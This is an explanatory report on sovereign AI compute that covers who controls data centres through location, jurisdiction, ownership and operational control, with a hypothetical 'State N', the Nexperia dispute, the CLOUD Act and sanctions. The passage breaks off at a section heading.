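# Operational control of compute and national claims to AI sovereignty

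## What a sovereign compute project contains and what it promises

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Sovereign compute is compute that a government says is under national control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments of the Global South alone announced more than $200 billion of spending on "sovereign AI" between 2024 and 2026. Canada, Britain and the European Union also have programmes.

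Governments use the word "sovereign" loosely. One may mean a supercomputer that a public university owns and runs, another a foreign company's cloud service located near the capital. The two can differ in whose courts can give orders to the staff, who collects the profits and who can switch the machines off. Those differences determine what a government can count on if it falls out with a supplier or the supplier's government. They also affect whether it can count on having the most capable AI models, known as frontier models.

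### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training is the process of finding them. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The first and most compute-intensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then refines the model with less compute and much more human labour. The finished weights are a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

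Inference, or running a trained model, happens every time someone asks the model a question. A single answer takes little compute, but questions arrive constantly, and newer "reasoning" models use more compute per answer because they work through intermediate steps first. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) notes that training needs thousands of chips working in lockstep and is very hard to move once established at a site, while operators can copy inference across several sites as long as those sites are near the users. A country whose data centre is far too small to train a frontier model may therefore still be able to run a good one.

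Developers let other people use their models in two main ways. Under hosted access, the developer or a cloud company keeps the weights, and the customer sends requests over a network. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The stricter definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces a model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

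Unlike hosted access, which a provider can end by closing an account, published weights cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the dangers of open-weight models, since users can also remove the safeguards. A government that fears being cut off will see the permanence of the release as the main attraction of such models.

### From the substation to the application

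Each part of an AI data centre depends on the parts below it, and a different party usually supplies each one.

The bottom layer is the site and its power supply. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so Syed and colleagues calculate that a modest cluster of 1,024 chips needs 1.31 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Cooling and power losses multiply that by about 1.2 in a very efficient new building and 1.8 in an ordinary one in a hot country, for a total of 1.57 to 2.35 megawatts. With evaporative cooling in the United Arab Emirates, the cluster would use about 34 million litres of water a year. OpenAI's whole fleet had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly a thousand times this cluster's power. Land, grid connection and water nearly always come from the host state (the state where the data centre stands) or from its utilities and landowners.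 Cruzes thinks this layer increasingly sets the limit, because buying chips is faster than building substations.

The building comes next, with its racks, power equipment and cooling. A property developer, telecom company or investment fund typically builds it and may then lease it to whoever runs the machines. Air cooling alone stops working somewhere above 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, and AI servers are dense enough to exceed that, so an existing government server hall often can't house them without an expensive refit.

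Most of the chips in a sovereign compute project are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics, or rival designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI tracks four American manufacturers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and one Chinese manufacturer (Huawei). Each chip comes with firmware, which is software that the manufacturer writes and updates. A buyer can therefore own the hardware outright and still depend on the manufacturer for the code that makes it work.

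The control plane is the software layer above the chips that allocates machines to users, grants access, manages encryption keys and installs updates. It normally belongs to the operator, the organisation that runs the data centre or its cloud service day to day, whether or not it owns them. The operator is often a cloud company, which rents out computing over a network, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Even frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

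The model's weights come from its developer, and the cloud company may store and serve them on the developer's behalf. The top layer is the application that a tax clerk or a radiologist uses. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Local software firms and government departments can build applications fairly cheaply, so a service may have a national name and work in the national language while every layer between the data centre building and the application comes from abroad.

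### What the word sovereignty means here

Sovereignty traditionally means a state's supreme authority within its own territory. Since the early 2000s policymakers have stretched the word to cover a right to control the country's digital environment, so it now has several meanings. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts these using a scheme from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. A state may want to regulate what crosses its borders, for example by requiring data to stay in the country. It may also want effective authority within its borders, to keep outside powers from having a say there, or to be recognised by other states as a serious player. A large deal with a foreign cloud company can help a state gain recognition but make it harder to keep outside powers from having a say.

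Yew and colleagues worry mainly about who gets to choose among the meanings of "sovereign". Companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and "AI factories", and may define the word to fit their products. The worry has some basis. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) includes the vendor's own description of all AWS regions as "sovereign-by-design".

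Hardly anybody in the debate uses "AI sovereignty" to mean self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* defines it as a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI infrastructure and its use. Participants in a June 2026 workshop, summarised in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, likewise thought governments mostly want to manage their dependence on others. This usage is sensible, but it leaves open which decisions must be independent, and of whom.

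Canada is funding sovereign compute, so it has had to define it. In April 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, opened a competition for a public AI supercomputer, with up to about 890 million Canadian dollars available over seven fiscal years. ISED's *Program guide* defines sovereign AI infrastructure as a "Canadian-located, Canadian-governed system" in which data residency, operational control and decision-making authority stay in the country. Canadian entities must own the core machines or control them by contract, so leasing is allowed. Foreign components are also allowed. Applicants must show they will have audit rights, including access to proprietary code under confidentiality agreements, so that Canadian experts can review changes to firmware and other software.

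On foreign interference, the department asks for safeguards to "limit instances" of an outside party unilaterally restricting the system's use. A requirement to "prevent" such restrictions would probably have disqualified every entry, given who makes the chips.

ISED's definition runs together four notions that are better kept apart:

- Location is where the machines physically stand.
- Jurisdiction is the question of whose law reaches the machines and the companies that own, run or supply them.
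- Ownership is who holds title to the assets or the shares in the company that has them (the law has further tests of who controls a company, and counting shares is only the start of them).
- Operational control is the practical ability to start, stop, allocate, inspect and change the system without another party's consent.

A country can have any one of these without the others. Cruzes makes a coarser distinction between legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance, formal ownership) and operational sovereignty (what a party can actually see and do), and argues that most policy discussion has been about legal sovereignty.

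### Four promises under one word

Ministers tend to justify public spending on sovereign compute with one or more of four promises: citizens' data will be safe, services will keep running, industry will grow, and the country will have the best AI. The data centre has to meet different requirements to fulfil each promise.

Protecting data is the oldest of these promises. ISED asks for "appropriate protections" for Canadian data and gives priority to keeping it in Canada. But a foreign operator that stores data in Canada may still have to answer to its home state, where it is headquartered or incorporated. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*).

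Continuity of service is the promise closest to the ordinary meaning of control. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) refers to "secure, reliable access" for Canadian innovators. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers commissioned Matt Clifford to write, calls for publicly owned or publicly allocated compute partly so that critical services can still get capacity "in times of market disruption". Shortages and supplier refusals both threaten continuity, but they call for different remedies. When chips are scarce and prices jump, a state that owns machines can give its hospitals priority. If a supplier stops serving the country, owning the machines may help much less, because that supplier could also run the control plane or serve the model.

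Of the promises made for sovereign compute, economic growth requires the least control. Clifford divides Britain's future compute into a sovereign part, a domestic part that private companies own and operate on British soil, and an international part available through partnerships. He expects the sovereign part to be the smallest and the domestic part to bring most of the economic benefit (jobs, investment, new service businesses). He wants to attract international capital to the domestic part, where foreign ownership is welcome. Data centres themselves may create fewer jobs than the speeches imply. Syed and colleagues cite a $300 million American investment in Africa Data Centres that produced 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. "Sovereign" can also describe a policy of supporting companies, in which compute is only one part. *One Year On*, the UK Government's January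 2026 update to the plan, describes a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI firms.

Clifford's slogan was that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and he recommended expanding the public AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, enough to train several AI models a year. He did not claim that these would be frontier models, and the sums involved make that unlikely. Canada's 890 million dollars must cover construction and operation over seven fiscal years, while OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion US dollars on compute in 2026 alone. Public money on the Canadian scale pays for serious research and for running models that somebody else trained. A government spending at this level that wants its citizens to have the strongest models will have to get them from the companies that make them, and having a data centre does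 not determine the terms.

### State N

Take an invented country, State N, whose government has just opened a data centre and called it sovereign. The building is on State N's soil. Its public investment fund owns the facility and the machines inside. A foreign cloud company runs it, the chips are foreign, and the main attraction for users is a foreign frontier model, which they reach through hosted access. Part by part, it looks like this:

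| Part | Who supplies it in State N |
| --- | --- |
| Site and power | State N's landowners and grid |
| Building | The public investment fund |
| Chips and firmware | A foreign manufacturer; the fund owns the chips, the manufacturer writes the firmware |
| Control plane | The foreign cloud company, as operator |
| Model weights | A foreign developer, through hosted access |
| Application | State N's ministries and local firms |

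State N hosts and owns the compute. Its law applies on the site, but the operator, the chip maker and the model developer each have a home state with its own laws. At first, the cloud company has most of the operational control.

Arrangements of this kind are common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States, existing and planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of them, but those were the big ones, and they made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose the American share of value was 56%. (These are rough figures: the researchers could identify no operator at all for 53% of the projects, and they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.)

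The closest real counterpart is in Riyadh, where AWS and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, plan to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in a facility they call an AI Zone (Amazon, *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure*, 2025). The chips will come from Nvidia and Amazon, and customers will reach leading models through Amazon Bedrock, a hosted service. The companies did not specify which of them will manage the chips, an important omission. By September 2026, the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology was describing the project's scale as up to 50 megawatts by 2028. That would power roughly 30,000 to 40,000 chips at the power draw of an H100 server, so the 2028 figure looks like the first stage of the larger plan.

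## Physical location: what the host state can and cannot do

People often confuse the physical location of compute with the operator's registered address or the place where a cloud provider stores data. A provider can store a hospital's records in the hospital's own country but process each question about them on chips in another. A minister could still truthfully say that the hospital stores its records at home.

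### Powers that come with the territory

International law gives a state authority over conduct on its territory, and over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on that territory. Richardson and colleagues trace the host state's claim over a data centre to this territorial principle, and add that other governments may also have claims. In practice, the principle gives the host state six powers.

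Two of these powers, over permits and grid connections, are strongest before construction starts. A developer needs planning permission, and usually environmental and water permits, which the authorities can refuse or grant with conditions. A two-megawatt cluster may fit into the existing network, but a gigawatt campus needs new lines and substations, and a utility that the state owns or regulates decides when it gets them. On 19 November 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would speed up permits for energy projects and make data centres pay for the transmission upgrades they cause, according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), an Associated Press report. Even a town can bargain if it controls the approval. President Trump said the next day that data centre builders in Louisiana pay teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, though Stan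 (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, notes that he didn't name the deal.

Once the site is running, the state can inspect it and tax it. Inspectors can count racks, copy serial numbers and meter the electricity. They can tell from the meter that the chips are busy, but they need the operator's logs to find out what the chips are computing. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep such records and check whether AI companies keep their promises about how they use compute. A host state could presumably require both by law. The state can also tax property, profits, electricity and imported chips, though many governments instead offer tax breaks to attract such sites.

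The last two powers are requisition and seizure. Requisition means temporarily taking over the use of property, usually in an emergency and for payment. Seizure means taking the property itself, and a foreign owner can often claim compensation under an investment treaty.

A government can use these powers to block, delay, charge for or seize a data centre. They are much less useful for making it work, particularly when the people who know how to run it are in another country.

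### How many countries have compute on their soil

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines who hosts AI compute at three levels: how much compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips inside.

Researchers took a census of public cloud services, which rent computing to any customer, covering nine providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists the providers as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. They found 225 regions, of which 132, spread over 33 countries, had AI chips.

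Thirty-three countries host AI compute from these providers, and most countries host none. Of the 33, 24 have hardware suited to training models and the other nine have hardware only for running them. The United States has 26 of the 132 regions, China has 22, the countries of the European Union have 27, and all other countries have the remaining 57. Brazil is the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa is the only African one.

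At the second level, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions on their own soil that a domestic company runs. The third level is narrower still, since most of the chips come from Nvidia, an American company. ITPro doesn't count the countries at that level. Going by the five manufacturers that Epoch AI tracks, only the United States and China have a major AI chip vendor, and even they depend on others for manufacturing, because factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of the chips in these regions.

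The census counts a region with a few hundred older chips the same as an enormous training site, so the EU's 27 regions don't mean that Europe has more compute than the United States. It also leaves out small local providers, as the researchers acknowledge, and because it covers only public clouds, it will miss a university supercomputer of the kind Canada is buying.

State N is also hard to classify at the second level. The researchers' abstract refers to the companies that *own* the data centres, while the passage ITPro quotes refers to data centres *operated* by domestically owned firms. Both wordings give the same result for Amazon in Virginia. In State N, the public investment fund owns everything and a foreign cloud company runs it, so State N passes under the abstract's wording and fails under the quoted passage's.

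### State N sends in the troops

If State N's soldiers occupied the data centre after a serious falling-out with the cloud company's home state, State N would gain no new property, because the fund already owns the building and the chips. The soldiers would control who enters and leaves, but what the state gained from that would depend on the logins, encryption keys, updates, spare parts and model weights.

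Soldiers who seize a data centre can force the staff to hand over their passwords. The passwords may not work for long, because the operator's system for checking them may run abroad, and head office can cancel the local accounts in minutes. Physical access is still valuable, because competent engineers can usually wipe a standard server and install their own software, and Nvidia's drivers are easy to get. Chips that a cloud company designed for its own service, such as Amazon's Trainium, would be harder to restart without that company's help.

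Wiping the servers also destroys the data on them, so the ministries would want to copy theirs first. Operators normally encrypt this data. The ministries can read it if they hold the keys, but if the operator keeps the keys abroad, they have only their own backups.

Updates stop at once, but the loss takes longer to do harm. An unpatched server will work much as before at first, unless some of its software has to check its licence with the vendor. Over time security holes accumulate, and State N has just antagonised a country with skilled hackers.

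Spare parts also run down slowly, because the engineers can use what is in stock and strip broken machines to repair others. If 5% of the chips failed for good each year, a cluster of 1,024 would still have about 880 after three years, though by then they would be several generations old.

State N's worst loss is the frontier model's weights. Its users reached the model through hosted access, and if the developer served it from abroad, the seized data center never held a copy. If there was a copy, it was probably encrypted on disk and readable only in the memory of running machines, which the operator could shut down remotely before soldiers reached the server hall. State N therefore can't count on getting the model by seizing the building. It can run an open-weight model on the seized chips, provided that someone can still download one or has kept a copy.

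So the troops get a stock of ageing general-purpose hardware, which local engineers could probably have running again within weeks, but they don't get the service that people were using the day before.

### Nexperia: one company, two governments

No government is known to have seized an AI data centre in this way, but something close happened to Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes basic components, such as transistors and diodes, that go into almost every car.

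On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 emergency law that let him block or reverse decisions by the chipmaker Nexperia. Within days a court in Amsterdam suspended the Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. This gave the Dutch side formal control of the company, but Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that about 70% of its shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China. On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned exports of finished parts from the plant. Local managers told staff that they need not follow orders from the Netherlands, and carmakers began to run short of chips. In late October headquarters stopped sending Dongguan the silicon wafers that the plant cuts up and packages. China then relaxed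 its ban, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, though the court's measures stayed in force.

The wafer cutoff hurt the Chinese plant but did not close it for good. The Chinese arm began looking for other wafers before the end of 2025, and by September 2026 Yicai was reporting that Dongguan had resumed operations. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the Chinese arm's top executive as saying that it went from the cutoff to mass production on 12-inch wafers in under eleven months. This is the company's own claim, published in a Chinese state newspaper, and starting mass production is not the same as matching the old output. Still, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) also describes the Chinese business as speeding up its separation from the European factories.

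The dispute over Nexperia is unresolved. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that a Chinese court froze more than €270 million of the company's assets, an example of a host state using its power of seizure without military force. In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to interfere in the company, and Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court's appointees are now looking for buyers for a stake. Wingtech says the appointees have proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but the appointees deny planning to divide the company.

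The Nexperia case is good evidence that a government can keep a plant on its soil running against the wishes of headquarters. But that government had three advantages that State N lacks. The managers on site took its side, the plant's workers knew how to run it, and many other firms could supply the missing input, wafers for simple transistors. Hardly any country could replace a foreign supplier of advanced AI chips, and only the developer has the weights of a closed frontier model.

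### Washington and the Finnish data centres

A host state's powers also depend on somebody building there, and the builder's home state may object. Google plans to spend at least €13 billion in 2027 and 2028 on data centres and other infrastructure at four sites in Finland, according to Telecompaper's *Google invests EUR 13 bln in Finnish data centre and infrastructure*. On 14 September 2026 President Trump posted that he was unhappy with the plan and wanted Google to reconsider. He said the company had gone to Finland because American permits seemed too hard to get (ServerNews, *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии*, 2026, in Russian). Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the next day that he was not very worried (Suopanki, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*, 2026).

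On 20 November Trump went much further. He told a White House press conference that American companies could build data centres abroad, but that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" because otherwise China "will take all of them". He also said that his administration would not let a project in Finland go ahead, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. Trump didn't name the company, though Google is the obvious candidate. He admitted that he had not yet told his own officials, and he gave no rate, date or definition of who would pay. Stan checked the White House's releases from that day and found no policy in them.

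No bill, order or public word of Google dropping the Finnish sites seems to have followed by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, so it could not come quickly, but the threat still matters because the administration has faster tools. In the same week, it issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, with China as the target. A company that needs the US government's goodwill may also quietly choose another site even without a tax. Finland can't make Google build, even if it grants every permit the company asks for.

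State N is somewhat less exposed, since its own fund paid for the building. It is unclear whether a cloud company that merely runs a data centre abroad would owe the tax.

### What a local data centre is good for

Governments have four main reasons to want the machines at home anyway: speed, resilience, jobs and bargaining weight.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds roughly 10 milliseconds to each round trip, and one 10,000 kilometres away adds 100. A delay of 100 milliseconds is hardly noticeable when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer. It matters more in a spoken conversation, and a lot for a program that calls the model 300 times in a row, where it adds up to half a minute. Speed is therefore a reason to have compute nearby, but a small country may do just as well with a data centre across the border.

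Resilience is a better argument for domestic data centres. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable, and repairs took about five weeks. A data centre on the islands could have kept local services going, but only if it could run without contacting servers overseas, with the model's weights and the login system on site. Hawkins and colleagues also think that attracting data centres can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but that doing so uses energy, water and land.

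Jobs are the weakest of the four, as the African project that Syed and colleagues cite suggests. Construction employs many people briefly, but a few dozen technicians can then run a large site.

The host state's bargaining power is harder to judge. Cruzes argues that regions which combine clean power, efficient cooling and fast fibre links will have a lasting advantage. Once a company has spent billions on a building there, it can't move it, so the host can press for better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in his work on mines and oilfields. But AI chips lose their value in a few years, while an oilfield keeps its value for decades, so the supplier regains the advantage each time the host wants a new generation of chips.

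The host state's leverage also depends on who paid for the infrastructure. Google has invested its own money in Finland, so it would have a great deal to lose in a dispute with the state. State N's fund paid for its own chips, so the foreign cloud company could leave and abandon almost nothing of its own. In this respect, a country that let a foreign company buy the machines may have more leverage.

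## Legal jurisdiction: whose orders reach the data centre

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. American lawyers usually divide it into three powers, which the American Society of International Law sets out. Jurisdiction to prescribe lets a state apply its law to someone, jurisdiction to adjudicate lets it bring them before its courts, and jurisdiction to enforce lets it make them comply or punish them for refusing. A state can pass a law about a server on another continent, but its police can't go there and unplug it without the host state's permission.

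The standard illustration is a 1926 collision on the high seas between the French steamer Lotus and a Turkish ship. When the Lotus docked in Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried one of its officers, and France protested that only French courts could try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, but also held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. So Turkey could apply its criminal law to a collision outside its waters, but it could arrest the officer only because he had come ashore.

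### Two claims on one building

A state needs some link to whatever it regulates abroad. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* quotes the usual American list of these links from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law. Under this list, a state may regulate what happens on its territory, what has effects there, the conduct of its nationals abroad, and conduct abroad that harms its nationals.

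Two of these links matter most for data centres. State N has a claim to jurisdiction because the data centre is on its territory (the territorial principle), and the cloud company's home state has one because the company is its national (the nationality principle). Neither claim cancels the other. The home states of the chip maker and the model developer have similar claims over those companies, and a country whose citizens' data is on the machines may also assert a claim.

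A court in the company's home state can order the parent company to act in State N and fine it every day until it complies. The home state needs no police in State N, because the company carries out the order with its own logins. Richardson and colleagues call an operator of this kind a jurisdictional "hook". This works only if the parent can access the machines or command the people who can.

State N can resist, for example by making it a crime for local staff to obey the foreign order. The company then faces two conflicting orders and will probably obey the government that can hurt it more. For most cloud companies that is the home state, where their directors live and most of their assets are.

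### How much compute American orders could reach

Richardson and colleagues built their dataset of 775 projects to measure how common this situation is. In mid-2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about sovereign compute projects in each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. The projects are spread over 123 countries, and those with published figures are worth a total of 360 billion dollars, but they predate much of the current building boom. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it.

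| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

(The columns don't all add up to 100 because the source figures are rounded.) Domestic operators account for only 11% of the value. The reported foreign share of about 53% includes all Chinese operators, even those in China, as well as the American ones. Chinese companies outside China have about 1%, so the foreign share is nearer 49%.

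The researchers then estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They take from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, the figure that 54% of world capacity is in the United States, where the territorial principle covers all of it. They assume that American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, as they do in the sample:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.54 + 0.22 = 0.76

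With the AI share of 56% in place of 48%, the answer is 0.80.

The sum treats the 36% of value with no known operator as non-American. If American companies ran all of it, their share abroad would be 84% and the total would be 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.84), or about 93%. If they ran the same share of the unknown part as of the known part, which is 48 out of 64, or 75%, the total would be about 89%. The true total is probably closer to 76% than to 89%, because Microsoft and Amazon usually announce their data centres, while a ministry's project may get only a line in the local press. Some planned projects may not have an operator yet.

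Accounting for China, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Public information on Chinese data centres is scarce, so the sample includes too few of them, and American companies run hardly any. If China has 15 of the 46 percentage points outside the United States, American companies operate none of that share, and the 48% holds for the remaining 31 points, the total falls to 0.54 + (0.31 × 0.48), or about 69%.

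The two figures in the sum also measure different things. Synergy's 54% is a share of hyperscale capacity, meaning very large data centres, while the 48% comes from a sample that includes university supercomputers and small government server halls. The 48% is also a share of money, including money for planned projects that may never be spent, and a dollar buys different amounts of compute in different countries. It's hard to say whether these differences make the result too high or too low. An estimate of between two thirds and nine tenths is about as precise as the data allow.

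Whatever the exact figure, it measures potential legal reach. For roughly three quarters of the world's compute, either the building is on US soil or the US government can address an order to an American company. Richardson and colleagues are clear that such a claim isn't control. For the overseas part, a law would have to authorise the particular order, and the company would have to be able to carry it out and willing to do so over the host state's objections. The evidence on whether this happens differs a great deal between orders to hand over data and orders to stop serving a customer.

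### Orders to hand over data

In 2013 American prosecutors in a drugs investigation obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court sided with the company. The Department of Justice then asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether a provider must disclose emails under its control "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad".

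Congress settled the question in March 2018, before the court could rule, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act as part of a spending bill. The act's main rule, now in the U.S. Code under *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States. The test is whether the company can get at the data, so a promise to keep records in the customer's country doesn't exempt them from disclosure.

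Under the Act, investigators need a warrant from an American judge, who must find reason to think that the data contains evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction, as Richard (2025) explains in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee. But the Act reaches the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and some foreign companies with American customers. It also lets the United States make agreements under which another country's police can send orders straight to American providers. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document site, a partner country may not use these orders to target Americans or anybody in the United States.

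Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from American providers without an individual warrant.

Other governments have similar laws. Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and companies to support and cooperate with the intelligence services, and article 10 lets those services work inside and outside China. Richard also lists India's 2023 data protection act, which can require anyone handling personal data, even abroad, to give it to the Indian state for purposes such as security. Under a 2023 EU regulation, a member state's authorities can order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored.

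In June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that French citizens' data hosted by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to the committee's English summary, *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he was under oath.

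Carniaux was describing the law, and no lawyer for an American cloud company could truthfully have given the guarantee. He did not say that Microsoft had ever handed over such data. In May 2026 Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign government. The minutes, *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), record that she could recall one case involving a private company in the past three years. AWS testified that it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

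The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, was unconvinced and asked how companies could publish exact counts when some orders are secret. Google's representative conceded that Google may publish only a broad range for FISA requests, such as 0 to 500. He was also the only representative to answer plainly when the inquiry asked what happens once a company has lost all its appeals. He said Google obeys the judge, whether the judge is American, French or Chilean.

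Such disclosures seem rare for European governments, although outsiders can't check this. For a ministry that uses AI, the exposed data would probably include stored prompts and the model's answers as well as ordinary files.

### What encryption can do

If a hospital encrypts its records before storing them in the cloud and keeps the key on its own premises, a court that orders the cloud provider to hand over the records gets only encrypted data. De Bilbao told the National Assembly that Microsoft couldn't provide readable data when the customer held the keys. But Richard reports that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, doesn't consider encryption enough because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too.

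Encryption protects data less fully when AI processes it, because chips need the readable text to answer a question about it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still far too slow for large models. Some newer chips offer a partial solution called confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted in memory and the processor decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the operator can't look into. The customer then has to trust the manufacturer, which designed the seal, writes its firmware and is often in the same country as the cloud company. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, as with most hosted access, the developer's system reads the prompt and may keep a copy.

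Still, encryption makes an order to hand over data much less useful. It doesn't protect against an order to stop serving a customer, because the operator can close an account or shut down a server without reading any data. State N's ministries could hold every key and keep their files secret, but lose the machines they need to process them.

### Orders to stop serving

Sanctions are the most direct way for a government to stop companies from serving someone. The US president can put a person, company or government body on a list, and American companies then need permission to provide them with goods or services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been on the list since August 2025. When Latombe asked, Google's representative confirmed that Guillou would be unable to open a Gmail account, even for private use.

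De Bilbao denied that Microsoft had cut off the court itself. Latombe also asked about an Indian company, presumably Nayara Energy, an oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. After the European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, the company lost its Microsoft email and other services for about a week. It got them back after suing in Delhi. India had not joined the EU sanctions.

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons, so their main effect is to block future deliveries of chips. Installed chips keep working, though a licence may set conditions that apply after delivery, and the rules can also cover firmware updates and spare parts. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify. They consider export controls the US government's most far-reaching lever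 over AI abroad, followed by its claims on operators. Operators matter because they can act on chips that have already arrived.

The companies' representatives told the National Assembly that a general cut-off was very unlikely. De Bilbao said it would be "suicidal" for Microsoft, given its investments in Europe. AWS pointed to its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026. This cloud has European staff and its own copy of the source code, so that it could keep running even if Europe lost contact with the rest of the world. AWS has also promised the cloud's customers twelve months' notice before ending a service.

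De Bilbao's argument is good for France as a whole, because Microsoft would lose a lot of money by leaving. It is much weaker for a single judge or a small country, whose business matters little to a large company. The notice period binds AWS when AWS decides to leave, but an American court would be unlikely to enforce it against a sanctions order that made the service illegal. Staff in Europe might refuse to carry out such an order, and having the source code would help them, but nobody has tested this.

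French legislators treat being cut off as a separate risk from having data taken. The Senate committee considered Bleu, a cloud service that the French companies Orange and Capgemini run using Microsoft's technology. American data laws don't reach its operators, but the committee still rejected it as a long-term solution because the American supplier could cut off the technology. Richard also separates the two risks, listing a country's safety from foreign orders to refuse service as a separate element of digital sovereignty.

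### State N's fund goes on the list

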